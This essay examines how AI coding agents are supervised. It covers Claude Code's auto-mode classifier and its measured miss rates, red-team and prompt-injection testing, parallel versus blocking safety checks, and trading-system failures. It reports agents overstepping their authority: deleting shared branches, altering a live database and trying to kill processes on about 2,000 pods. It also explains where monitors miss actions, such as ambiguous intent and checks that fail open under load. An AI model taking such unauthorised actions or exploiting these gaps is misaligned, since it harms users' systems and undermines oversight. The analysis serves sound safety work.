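Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed almost any command, and the share of users who had one was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off entirely, even though one way to do this is an option called "dangerously skip permissions". Users could make that choice alone, and it saved them time immediately.

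Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined usage from late 2025 to early 2026, found that experienced users were more likely to let Claude Code run without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops.

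Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions would happen anyway, because a user who approves every command can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

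An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. Such actions seem to be rare. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. But if they were spread at random, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

In the same sample, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Supervision was therefore lowest on the kind of task where an early mistake can affect the most later steps. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's turn length also rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

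### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as an option for people who found the prompts too slow but did not want to work without any check. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Claude Code lets some actions through unchecked. These include reading and searching files, editing files inside the project folder, and anything that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. It ignores rules so broad that they would let any program run.
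2. A fast filter looks at everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the same model looks at it again and reasons step by step before it decides.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
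5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running where it cannot ask anyone, the run ends.

Auto mode holds the action until the verdict arrives, unlike systems that run checks alongside an action. It therefore keeps a review step but makes it much shorter.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because an attacker could plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Without those results, the classifier may lack information it needs to judge an action. For example, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier does not have the list showing whose job that is.

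Auto mode mainly targets overreach, where an agent trying to help goes beyond what its user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. In another, an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database. In August, Anthropic described a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

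### Where speed and cost shaped the design

Edits inside the project skip the classifier, partly to avoid delaying routine coding. Anthropic also notes that developers can review these edits later, because version control records every change. For source files, it is reasonable to rely on a later review instead of an early check, provided that somebody does the review.

Cost explains the split between a fast filter and a slower reasoning stage. Reasoning about every action would be expensive, and most actions pass the filter after a one-word answer. The reasoning stage is also cheaper than it looks, because it can reuse almost all the text that the model has already processed for the filter. Anthropic tested the filter alone and then the whole system:

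| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The filter alone would have cost less to run and been safer, because the system misses more than twice as much overreach with the reasoning stage added. But the filter alone has an 8.5% false alarm rate, so an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions, and Claude Code would start asking the user again. The reasoning stage lowers the rate to 0.4%, which raises that number to about 5,000 actions and spares users the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

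Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often agents overreach and how much damage they do. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are overreach, the reasoning stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more harmful action. Most users would accept this if the harmful action deleted a scratch file, but not if it deleted a customer database.

The 17% is also uncertain. It amounts to about nine misses out of 52, and with so small a sample the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That range accounts only for chance. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. The nine misses may also include actions that an employee had refused, which auto mode would have let through.

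Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated weak evidence as consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Changing the classifier's instructions did not fix this without creating problems that outweighed the benefit.

Auto mode also had to be cheap enough for people to leave it on. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned of a small effect on cost and latency. In August the company stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's share of the processing, which removed a financial reason to work without any check.

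### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the prompt's text had changed.

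Anthropic reports that the testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The approval prompt provided little protection when these testers used it.

| Check | Commands stopped | Commands let through |
|---|---|---|
| Testers alone | 143 | 910 |
| Auto mode alone | 937 | 116 |
| Both together | 943 | 110 |

Adding the testers to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, partly because the two tended to miss the same ones. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 commands that auto mode missed.

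Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although testers who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts, so those still being tested late in a session may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue within the session cannot be the main problem, because testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened to a test system.

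Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan only because they wanted something different, so the figure does not show that they would catch 39% of dangerous plans, but it does suggest that they read the plans. A plan sets out the whole task at once, while a permission request may come after dozens of others and concern a command that the user does not fully understand.

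### Testing the claim that little was lost

Taken at face value, the experiment means that a user who switches from prompts to auto mode loses very little protection. People would have stopped six commands that auto mode missed, or 0.6% of the total, while auto mode stopped 800 that people approved. For the quarter of sessions that used to start with no prompts, auto mode adds a check.

Anthropic ran the study, however, and it benefits when Claude Code runs longer. Its August announcement says that auto mode makes models built for long tasks more practical. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Vorwerck calls human oversight of long or parallel sessions "the bottleneck". An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck about an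 agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three proposed changes to review in the morning. Under the old default, the agent would have stopped at the first approval prompt after the engineer went to bed.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at companies that have adopted it submit about 25% more changes for code review. The users who switched may have been more productive to begin with. If auto mode did cause the increase, the extra work for reviewers offsets part of the time saved on prompts. In the queueing model used above for code review, if a team can review ten changes an hour and receives eight, each change takes 30 minutes on average, including the wait. With 25% more changes, the team receives ten an hour and the average wait keeps growing.

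The testers differed from ordinary users in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, but they knew someone was judging their work, which should have made them more careful. To match auto mode, real users would have to catch dangerous commands about six and a half times as often as the testers did.

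But a human reviewer can be worth keeping even if the classifier performs better. A careful reviewer who caught half of the 116 commands that auto mode missed would cut the number of misses to 58. Auto mode is a large gain for someone who clicks "approve" by reflex, but it may be a loss for someone who reads every command. Anthropic acknowledged this in March, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for such users.

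Data from real use give only limited evidence about whether auto mode is safer than manual approval. From May to June 2026, Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic was advising them to check high-stakes work by hand. If they followed that advice, the manual sessions would have involved more live databases and more chances of serious harm, regardless of which check worked better. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so auto mode's percentage would look lower if the safety systems flagged its sessions more often for trivial reasons.

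Two outside firms have also tested auto mode, but the results Anthropic published include no comparison with human reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples and helped Anthropic reduce its miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, hiding malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with approval prompts off and no added safeguards, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

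Simon Willison, a developer who often writes about the security of coding agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm.

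### When the user has not said where to stop

The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous. Overreach is harder to judge, because the same command can be right or wrong depending on what the user meant. Deleting old files from a shared folder is fine if they belong to the user but a serious mistake if they belong to a colleague.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on this kind of problem. They wrote 128 tasks with a clear goal but no statement of how far the agent could go or how risky the work was. Across the 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the task permitted (margin of error about 74% to 87%). This figure includes actions that never reached the classifier. Among the 160 that did, the classifier missed 70.3% of the forbidden actions and blocked 31.9% of the permitted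 ones.

As Ji and colleagues note, the 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, while Anthropic used cases from its employees' ordinary work. Before the test appeared, Anthropic had already warned in the launch announcement that the classifier might allow risky actions "if user intent is ambiguous" or if it had too little information about the user's systems. It recommended running auto mode in isolated environments.

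A newer version of Claude Code's classifier did better on the same tasks but still did poorly. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that it missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). With samples this small, these results are not clear evidence that it could tell forbidden actions from permitted ones. It was also inconsistent, missing 10 and then 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions when the researchers submitted them twice more. Miss rates were 93% for OpenAI's Codex and 80% for Alibaba's Qwen Code.

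Missing information was the main reason. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier commands. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request saying what the agent could touch, such as a particular person's files in a particular environment. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the added sentence, none proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks that Claude Code left in the correct final state rose from 25% to 94%.

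The best argument that something was lost with the old prompts is that the user knows the unwritten rules. A developer who sees a command to delete a colleague's files can refuse it at once, while the classifier cannot know that the request covered only the developer's own files. Nobody has measured how often people catch these cases. The testers' 13.6% suggests that many users would also approve these commands, but the testers had no unwritten rules of their own to apply.

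How much this matters also depends on how often real requests are vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that when instructions left out important details, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. That study also used deliberately incomplete instructions, but several of the examples Anthropic adapted from its own incident log involve incomplete instructions too, such as a request to "clean up old branches".

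Writing one sentence at the start of a task takes less of the user's time than answering 50 prompts during it, and users already give more attention to plans than to single commands. An agent could include in its plan a question about whose files it may delete. But the sentences in the experiment were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key. A real developer will forget some of the limits, and Yang and colleagues did not test what happens then.

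### Human review of high-stakes changes

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some customers have kept human review where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, told Vorwerck that when he works on production infrastructure, he switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

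This arrangement relies on users to notice that a task is high-stakes before they start it, and manual approval is no longer the default. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on all plans. Manual approval remains available and is recommended for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

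Manual approval is also easy to turn off. By September, Anthropic had added an option to the prompts for many shell commands that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. A tired user sees this option when the prompts are most annoying, including during the sensitive work for which Anthropic recommends manual approval.

Other users don't know that they should switch to manual approval. A programmer like Alexey Grigorev, whose setup mistake exposed his live website to deletion, would see no reason to turn it on.

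Fixed rules do not depend on the user's foresight. Administrators can forbid particular commands in every mode. By default, Claude Code also asks before it runs a command it recognises as deleting a critical folder, even when the other prompts are switched off. Users are more likely to read that prompt because it should appear rarely.

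## Safety checks run in parallel to save time

Claude Code's auto mode holds an action until its classifier returns a verdict. A check like this, which must finish before the action starts, is called serial or blocking. A parallel check runs at the same time as the action, so it adds little or no latency, but the action may finish before the verdict arrives.

### What half a second is worth

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps of 3 seconds each. In each step, the model spends 2.9 seconds choosing an action and a tool carries it out in 0.1 seconds. A separate model needs half a second to check each action. With serial checks, the run takes 40 × 3.5 = 140 seconds. With parallel checks, it takes 120 seconds, because each check finishes while the agent is choosing its next action. That saves 14% of the time, which hardly matters to someone who won't read the result right away.

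Spoken conversation leaves less time for safety checks. If a voice agent has 0.8 seconds to reply before the silence becomes awkward, a 0.3-second check uses more than a third of that time, leaving half a second for speech recognition, the model and the synthetic voice.

The risk of running a safety check in parallel depends on the action. In the 40-step example, the tool finishes 0.4 seconds before the verdict arrives. If the agent only looked up an order, it can discard the result. If it sent a payment or an email, or deleted a file with no backup, the verdict comes too late to prevent the harm.

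A check that finishes after the action can still limit the damage. The agent needs 2.9 seconds to choose its next action, so a half-second check can stop the run after one bad action. In the refund shop, a parallel check could not stop the agent from sending the $400 refund, but it could keep the wrong figure out of the accounts and the confirmation email. If the payment service also held each refund for an hour, the check could cancel the payment before it went out. Together, the hold and the parallel check would work like a serial check, without making the agent wait.

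### Voice agents

Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed needed real-time responses. Two of those five built voice agents, and both reported continuous engineering work to match the speed of human conversation.

While other teams relied on step limits, one built a database that pairs each type of request with a ready-made action. The system matches each incoming request to the most similar type and uses its action, which cut response times by orders of magnitude. The model no longer reasons through each new case, but a person could review the ready-made actions in advance, with no caller waiting. The main remaining danger is a wrong match, because similar sentences such as "Cancel my order" and "Cancel my order if it hasn't shipped" can call for different actions.

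Neither method removes a safety check, though other voice developers see checks as a source of delay. In *How does Azure gpt vs Open AI gpt has such latency difference?*, a thread on a forum for voice-agent developers, a contributor lists the content filter in Microsoft's Azure service among the causes of slow replies, along with the distance to data centres, since some requests have to cross an ocean.

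### The settings that vendors offer

Several vendors let developers choose between blocking and parallel checks. OpenAI's *Guardrails* covers the Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A guardrail is an automatic check on an agent's input, output or tool use. Microsoft's *Content streaming* and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* cover filters on streamed text, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes.

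| Check | Default | Alternative | What the maker says the parallel mode risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, user's request | Parallel | Blocking | The agent may already have run tools or used paid processing |
| Microsoft, streamed text | Blocking, in chunks | Parallel | Users may see harmful text before the filter reacts |
| AWS, streamed text | Blocking, in chunks | Parallel | Users may see inappropriate text, and the filter cannot mask sensitive information |

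OpenAI recommends the blocking mode to developers who "prefer safety and cost over latency". Blocking adds latency but saves money when the guardrail rejects a request, because the developer doesn't pay for the agent to work on it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

In *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, the GitHub user rach (2025) raised an early objection to the parallel default: an agent that manages files might delete one before the guardrail against deletion had finished running. An OpenAI maintainer replied that this was the intended behaviour and that developers could run the check first in their own code. Developers can now do this with a built-in setting.

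The parallel default is less dangerous than it may appear, because it applies to the check on the user's request, which runs once, at the start. If that check takes half a second and the model needs 2.9 seconds to choose its first tool call, the verdict arrives before any tool runs. The danger is greater when the guardrail is a slow model and the agent is fast.

The setting would not affect the $400 mistake in the refund shop, because the customer's message is harmless and the error happens later, when the agent looks up the wrong order. OpenAI's tool guardrails could catch it because they run before every call to the tools they protect, whichever mode the developer chose for the first check. But they do not cover some built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands.

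Microsoft's parallel filter, called asynchronous, sends text immediately and guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the offending passage. A short reply could therefore reach the user in full before any warning. Microsoft recommends the blocking mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools. It tells developers who choose the asynchronous mode to be ready to remove text already on the screen. If the filter flags protected material late, Microsoft's promise to defend the customer against copyright claims may also no longer apply.

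Slow speech can act as a buffer. A model that writes 400 characters a second produces 1,000 in 2.5 seconds, but a voice speaking 15 characters a second has spoken fewer than 40 of them by then. If the parallel safety check raises a warning at that point, a voice agent could cut off the rest. A program that executes commands as soon as they stream in has no such buffer.

Microsoft now offers the faster mode, the asynchronous filter, to all customers. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* described it as a preview feature for customers whom Microsoft had approved to modify their filters. Wider access makes it easier to give up slack but doesn't show how many customers have done so, and the slower mode is still the default.

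Some developers encounter the choice only as a performance problem. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular programming toolkit, includes a fix that users reported for text arriving slowly in big chunks. They switched the filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". The page does not mention that harmful text may then appear before the filter reacts, so a developer who follows the advice may remove the delay without realising it had a purpose.

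### Smaller, rarer and skipped checks

Besides running checks in parallel, a company can save time by using a smaller model as the checker. This puts less money and computing power into catching faults, but the loss may be small. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of checking a model's output and found that a single check could multiply latency by up to 28.9 and cost by up to 53.2. The more expensive methods were not always more accurate, and some checks made the results worse.

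Checking only a sample saves more, but it works much better against repeated faults than rare ones. If the refund shop checks a random 10% of refunds and the check catches 80% of bad ones, each bad refund has an 8% chance of being caught. A single $400 mistake would usually go undetected. But if a pricing error makes every refund wrong, the chance of catching at least one of the first 50 is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98%, and someone could then halt the rest.

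A company can check the steps where errors do the most harm instead of sampling at random. To find these steps, Ro and colleagues planted faults in over 100 workflows and recorded more than 15,000 runs. Faults in the last step damaged the final answer most, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did less damage because later steps often corrected them. Their system, Sherlock, therefore checks the last step, then the first, and then the middle steps that combine the most inputs.

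If the refund pipeline has only two checks, that rule would put them on the reading of the complaint and the confirmation email, leaving the payment between them unchecked. The rule suits tasks where only the final answer matters, but it is wrong for this pipeline because no later step can correct a payment already sent.

A company must also decide what happens when a check does not finish in time. A system that "fails open" continues without the check, while one that "fails closed" stops. Microsoft stated in a 2025 version of the manual for its filter that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response includes an error message, so an application can detect the missing filtering if its developer programmed it to check. OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

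Failing open removes the most checks when the system is busiest. For example, a checking service might have capacity for 10 requests a second and a limit of 2 seconds per check. Under the queueing model used above for code review, the share of checks that exceed the limit is e^(−2(10 − λ)), where λ is the number of requests arriving per second.

| Requests per second | Utilisation | Checks that time out |
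|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 90% | 14% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 37% |

These figures assume that a late check stays in the queue until it finishes. If the service abandons late checks, fewer will time out, but the share that does still climbs steeply near full capacity. A test on a quiet day could therefore make the check appear to cover almost every action, even though over a third of actions would skip it during a rush. A fault that sends an agent into a loop of rapid actions could cause such a rush.

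If a pipeline fails closed, agents can't proceed without the check, so an outage in the checking service stops every agent that depends on it. This is also tight coupling, but a stopped refund usually does less harm than a wrong one. A shop could fail closed for payments and fail open for order lookups.

### Starting the next step early

Speculative execution saves time by predicting an agent's next step and starting it early. While a large model is still reading the complaint about the kettle, a smaller one might predict that the order will need to be looked up and start the search. If the large model then requests the same search, the result is ready or on its way. Otherwise, the system discards the prediction. *SPORK* (2026) attributes growing interest in this technique to faster models, which leave agents spending a larger share of their time waiting for tools.

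Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, predicted the next action correctly up to 55% of the time and cut latency by up to 20%. They also derived a formula for the share of time saved over a long run:

saving = p / (1 + p) × α / (α + β)

Here p is the chance that a guess leads to the right next call, α is the speed of the guessing model and β is the speed of the real call. If guesses are right 55% of the time and the guessing model is four times as fast as the real call, the saving is 0.355 × 0.8, or about 28%. The saving cannot exceed 50%, even with instant and perfect guesses, because this version guesses only one step ahead. The formula assumes that guesses succeed independently and that response times follow an exponential distribution.

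Ye and colleagues call their method lossless, meaning that the outcome is the same as if the agent had taken every step in order. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) makes a similar claim, reasoning that the system discards its wrong guesses. The claim holds only if a discarded action has no lasting effect. Ye and colleagues therefore require that wrong guesses either have no effect visible outside the system or can be undone by it.

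Actions can be hard to undo fully. Ye and colleagues suggest repairs such as refunding or replacing an order, but if a shop refunds a customer by mistake, taking the money back does not restore the original situation. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) is stricter and rules out taking irreversible actions, such as sending an email or charging a card, on a guess, however much time it might save.

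*SPECMEM* (2026) simulated streams of 400 tool calls, 45% of them to tools that moved money, deleted data or had other irreversible effects. For each call, the system guessed that the user wanted the same thing as last time. Running every accepted guess led to 124 wrong irreversible actions. Running only high-confidence guesses reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. A rule that held back every tool labelled as having side effects reduced the number to zero. The rule guarantees this result by design, but only if the labels are correct. If a developer labels a tool as read-only without knowing that it also emails the customer, wrong guesses will send emails.

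Even a read-only tool call can reveal information. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) points out that calls made on a guess and then abandoned raise privacy problems, although they change nothing in the task. If an agent handling a medical claim guesses that it will need to search an outside website for a particular disease and runs the search early, the website receives the query whether or not the agent needed it.

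Wrong guesses also use up spare capacity. If an agent guesses at every step and 45% of its guesses are wrong, the shop's order database receives 45% more lookups. A database at 70% utilisation would then be slightly over capacity, and every agent that uses it would have to wait. Ye and colleagues assume that tools can handle the extra calls, and they expect this to hold under modest traffic.

Some faster methods do not preserve the result exactly. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a small model works out a chain of actions and tries them on an isolated copy of the environment. If the large model's next action matches the first in the chain, the system accepts the rest too. This cut latency by 18.59% on a set of telephone-support tasks, with the same overall accuracy as taking the steps one by one. But the large model no longer checks the small model's later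 actions by choosing each step itself. The mistakes could therefore be different or more serious, even if average accuracy is the same.

Other designs accept a guess that is close enough. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) lets an agent continue from a predicted tool result and keeps the work if the real result has the same meaning "within a defined tolerance". Sherlock similarly starts the following steps while a check runs in the background, and rolls them back only if the corrected output differs enough from the original. A threshold based on similar wording could miss an error such as "refund $400" instead of "refund $40", because the two differ by only one character.

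Sherlock nevertheless shows that parallel checks can add safety. On average, its accuracy was 18.3% higher than without checks, and it took up to 48.7% less time than a system that waited for each verdict. It works best when checks rarely change the output. For instructions, code and mathematics, the output after a check commonly matched the original in 60% to 80% of cases. For tasks that used tools, some checkers left as little as 10% to 13% of outputs unchanged, so a system that continued before the verdict would often have to redo its work.

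### Saving time without losing the check

Most of the delay disappears if only actions that could do lasting harm have to wait for their checks. If four of the 40 actions in the earlier example are of this kind, the run takes 122 seconds, compared with 140 if every action waits. OpenAI similarly recommends placing checks next to tools that have side effects and pausing for human approval before sensitive actions such as cancellations and shell commands.

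A system can also hold back an action's effects while the agent keeps working. *TomasuLLM* (2026) hides the effects of an early action until the main agent asks for the same action and the system has validated the result. *AOSpec* (2026) uses sandboxes that can reverse changes to files and running programs, and excludes any action whose effects it cannot isolate. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) applies a proposed action to a temporary copy of the relevant records and tests whether the result breaks a rule before allowing or blocking the real action. The copy stores only what changed, so the test stays fast even when the records are large.

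A safety check can start earlier when the next actions are known in advance. Robots often plan a sequence of movements at once, so *SAVE-WAM* (2026) checks the upcoming movements while the robot carries out the current ones. The robot never has to wait if each check finishes before the movements it covers are due. The check relies on a slightly older view of the scene, so it could miss a person who has just stepped into the robot's path.

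If an action needs several checks, they can run in parallel. Checks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 seconds take one second in sequence but half a second in parallel, even if the action waits for all of them. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this for independent checks but warns of errors when a check alters the text. If one check removes a card number while another is reading the same message, the result can depend on which finishes first.

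A voice agent can combine a quick reply with a slow check. A caller who asks for a refund expects an answer within a second but doesn't expect the money that fast. The agent can say it is looking into the request while a blocking check compares the refund with the order.

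## Automated trading: a speed race and the delays imposed on it

Trading software often acts within millionths of a second, far less than the third of a second a voice agent may have for a safety check. The firms that run this software compete on speed. Software took over most financial trading from people in the 1990s and 2000s, so exchanges and regulators have had time to try several ways of restoring slack.

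### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down for the day fell about another 5% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. In the official report, staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash to one large sale in a nervous market. A fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

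High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and resell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and passed them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price stopped falling and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and objects to blaming the large sale for the fall. The timing supports CME's account of the pause, although CME has an interest in defending its safeguards and its customers, and one episode cannot show that the price would have kept falling without the pause.

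No trading pause for individual shares covered every exchange. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders could go to exchanges that had not slowed it. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in American shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the loss happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

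The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that day. To take part, Knight had written new code for its router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not test the function again. If anything switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep running even when the order was complete.

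From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review. A gradual installation often works as a buffer, but this one probably could not have exposed the mistake, because the orders that used the setting did not begin until 1 August.

Knight had one more chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some orders arrived early, and from 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so the almost hour and a half before the open provided no useful slack.

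When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for purchases and sales that Knight had already completed, turning 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit and could not stop orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which switched on Power Peg there too. In Perrow's terms, the system was complex, so the obvious repair could do harm, and tightly coupled, so engineers had no time to check the repair first.

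Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, which grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. The account where they first appeared had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At the average rate, the positions would have passed it in about a second. Even an enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and if losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. A program could have added up the orders, although no person could have reviewed them one by one.

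The SEC does not say that Knight skipped a review to save time or money, although Knight had less than a month between the SEC's approval of the stock exchange's programme on 3 July and the programme's start. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the router's group had none, and the unused code had been there for nine years. As with the missing approvals at Amazon, the record shows that a safeguard was missing but not why. The SEC does conclude that "a simple double-check" could have found the missed server.

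A rule against this kind of accident had applied since July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits before they reach an exchange. Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, but the staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

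In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send bad orders. The following March, its chief executive signed the annual certificate the rule required, which stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Despite the paperwork the rule produced, the router still had no working limit.

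### Why no firm can slow down alone

Firms have spent heavily on speed. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a privately built $300 million cable between New York and Chicago. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame this spending on the way exchanges process orders.

Suppose a firm offers to sell a share at $10.00 and public news makes it worth $10.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while its rivals try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so somebody gains five cents by being first even if everyone learned the news at the same instant. If ten equally fast firms take part, the firm that made the offer will lose the race nine times out of ten.

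Suppose two equally fast firms share $10 million a year from such races, and a faster connection costs $2 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race. The table shows what a firm earns, depending on its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival keeps its old connection | Rival buys the faster one |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its old connection | $5 million | $0 |
| Firm buys the faster one | $8 million | $3 million |

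Whatever the rival does, the firm earns $3 million more by buying. So both buy, and each earns $3 million instead of the $5 million it would earn if neither bought. Investors also pay, because firms that post offers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover the money they lose in races.

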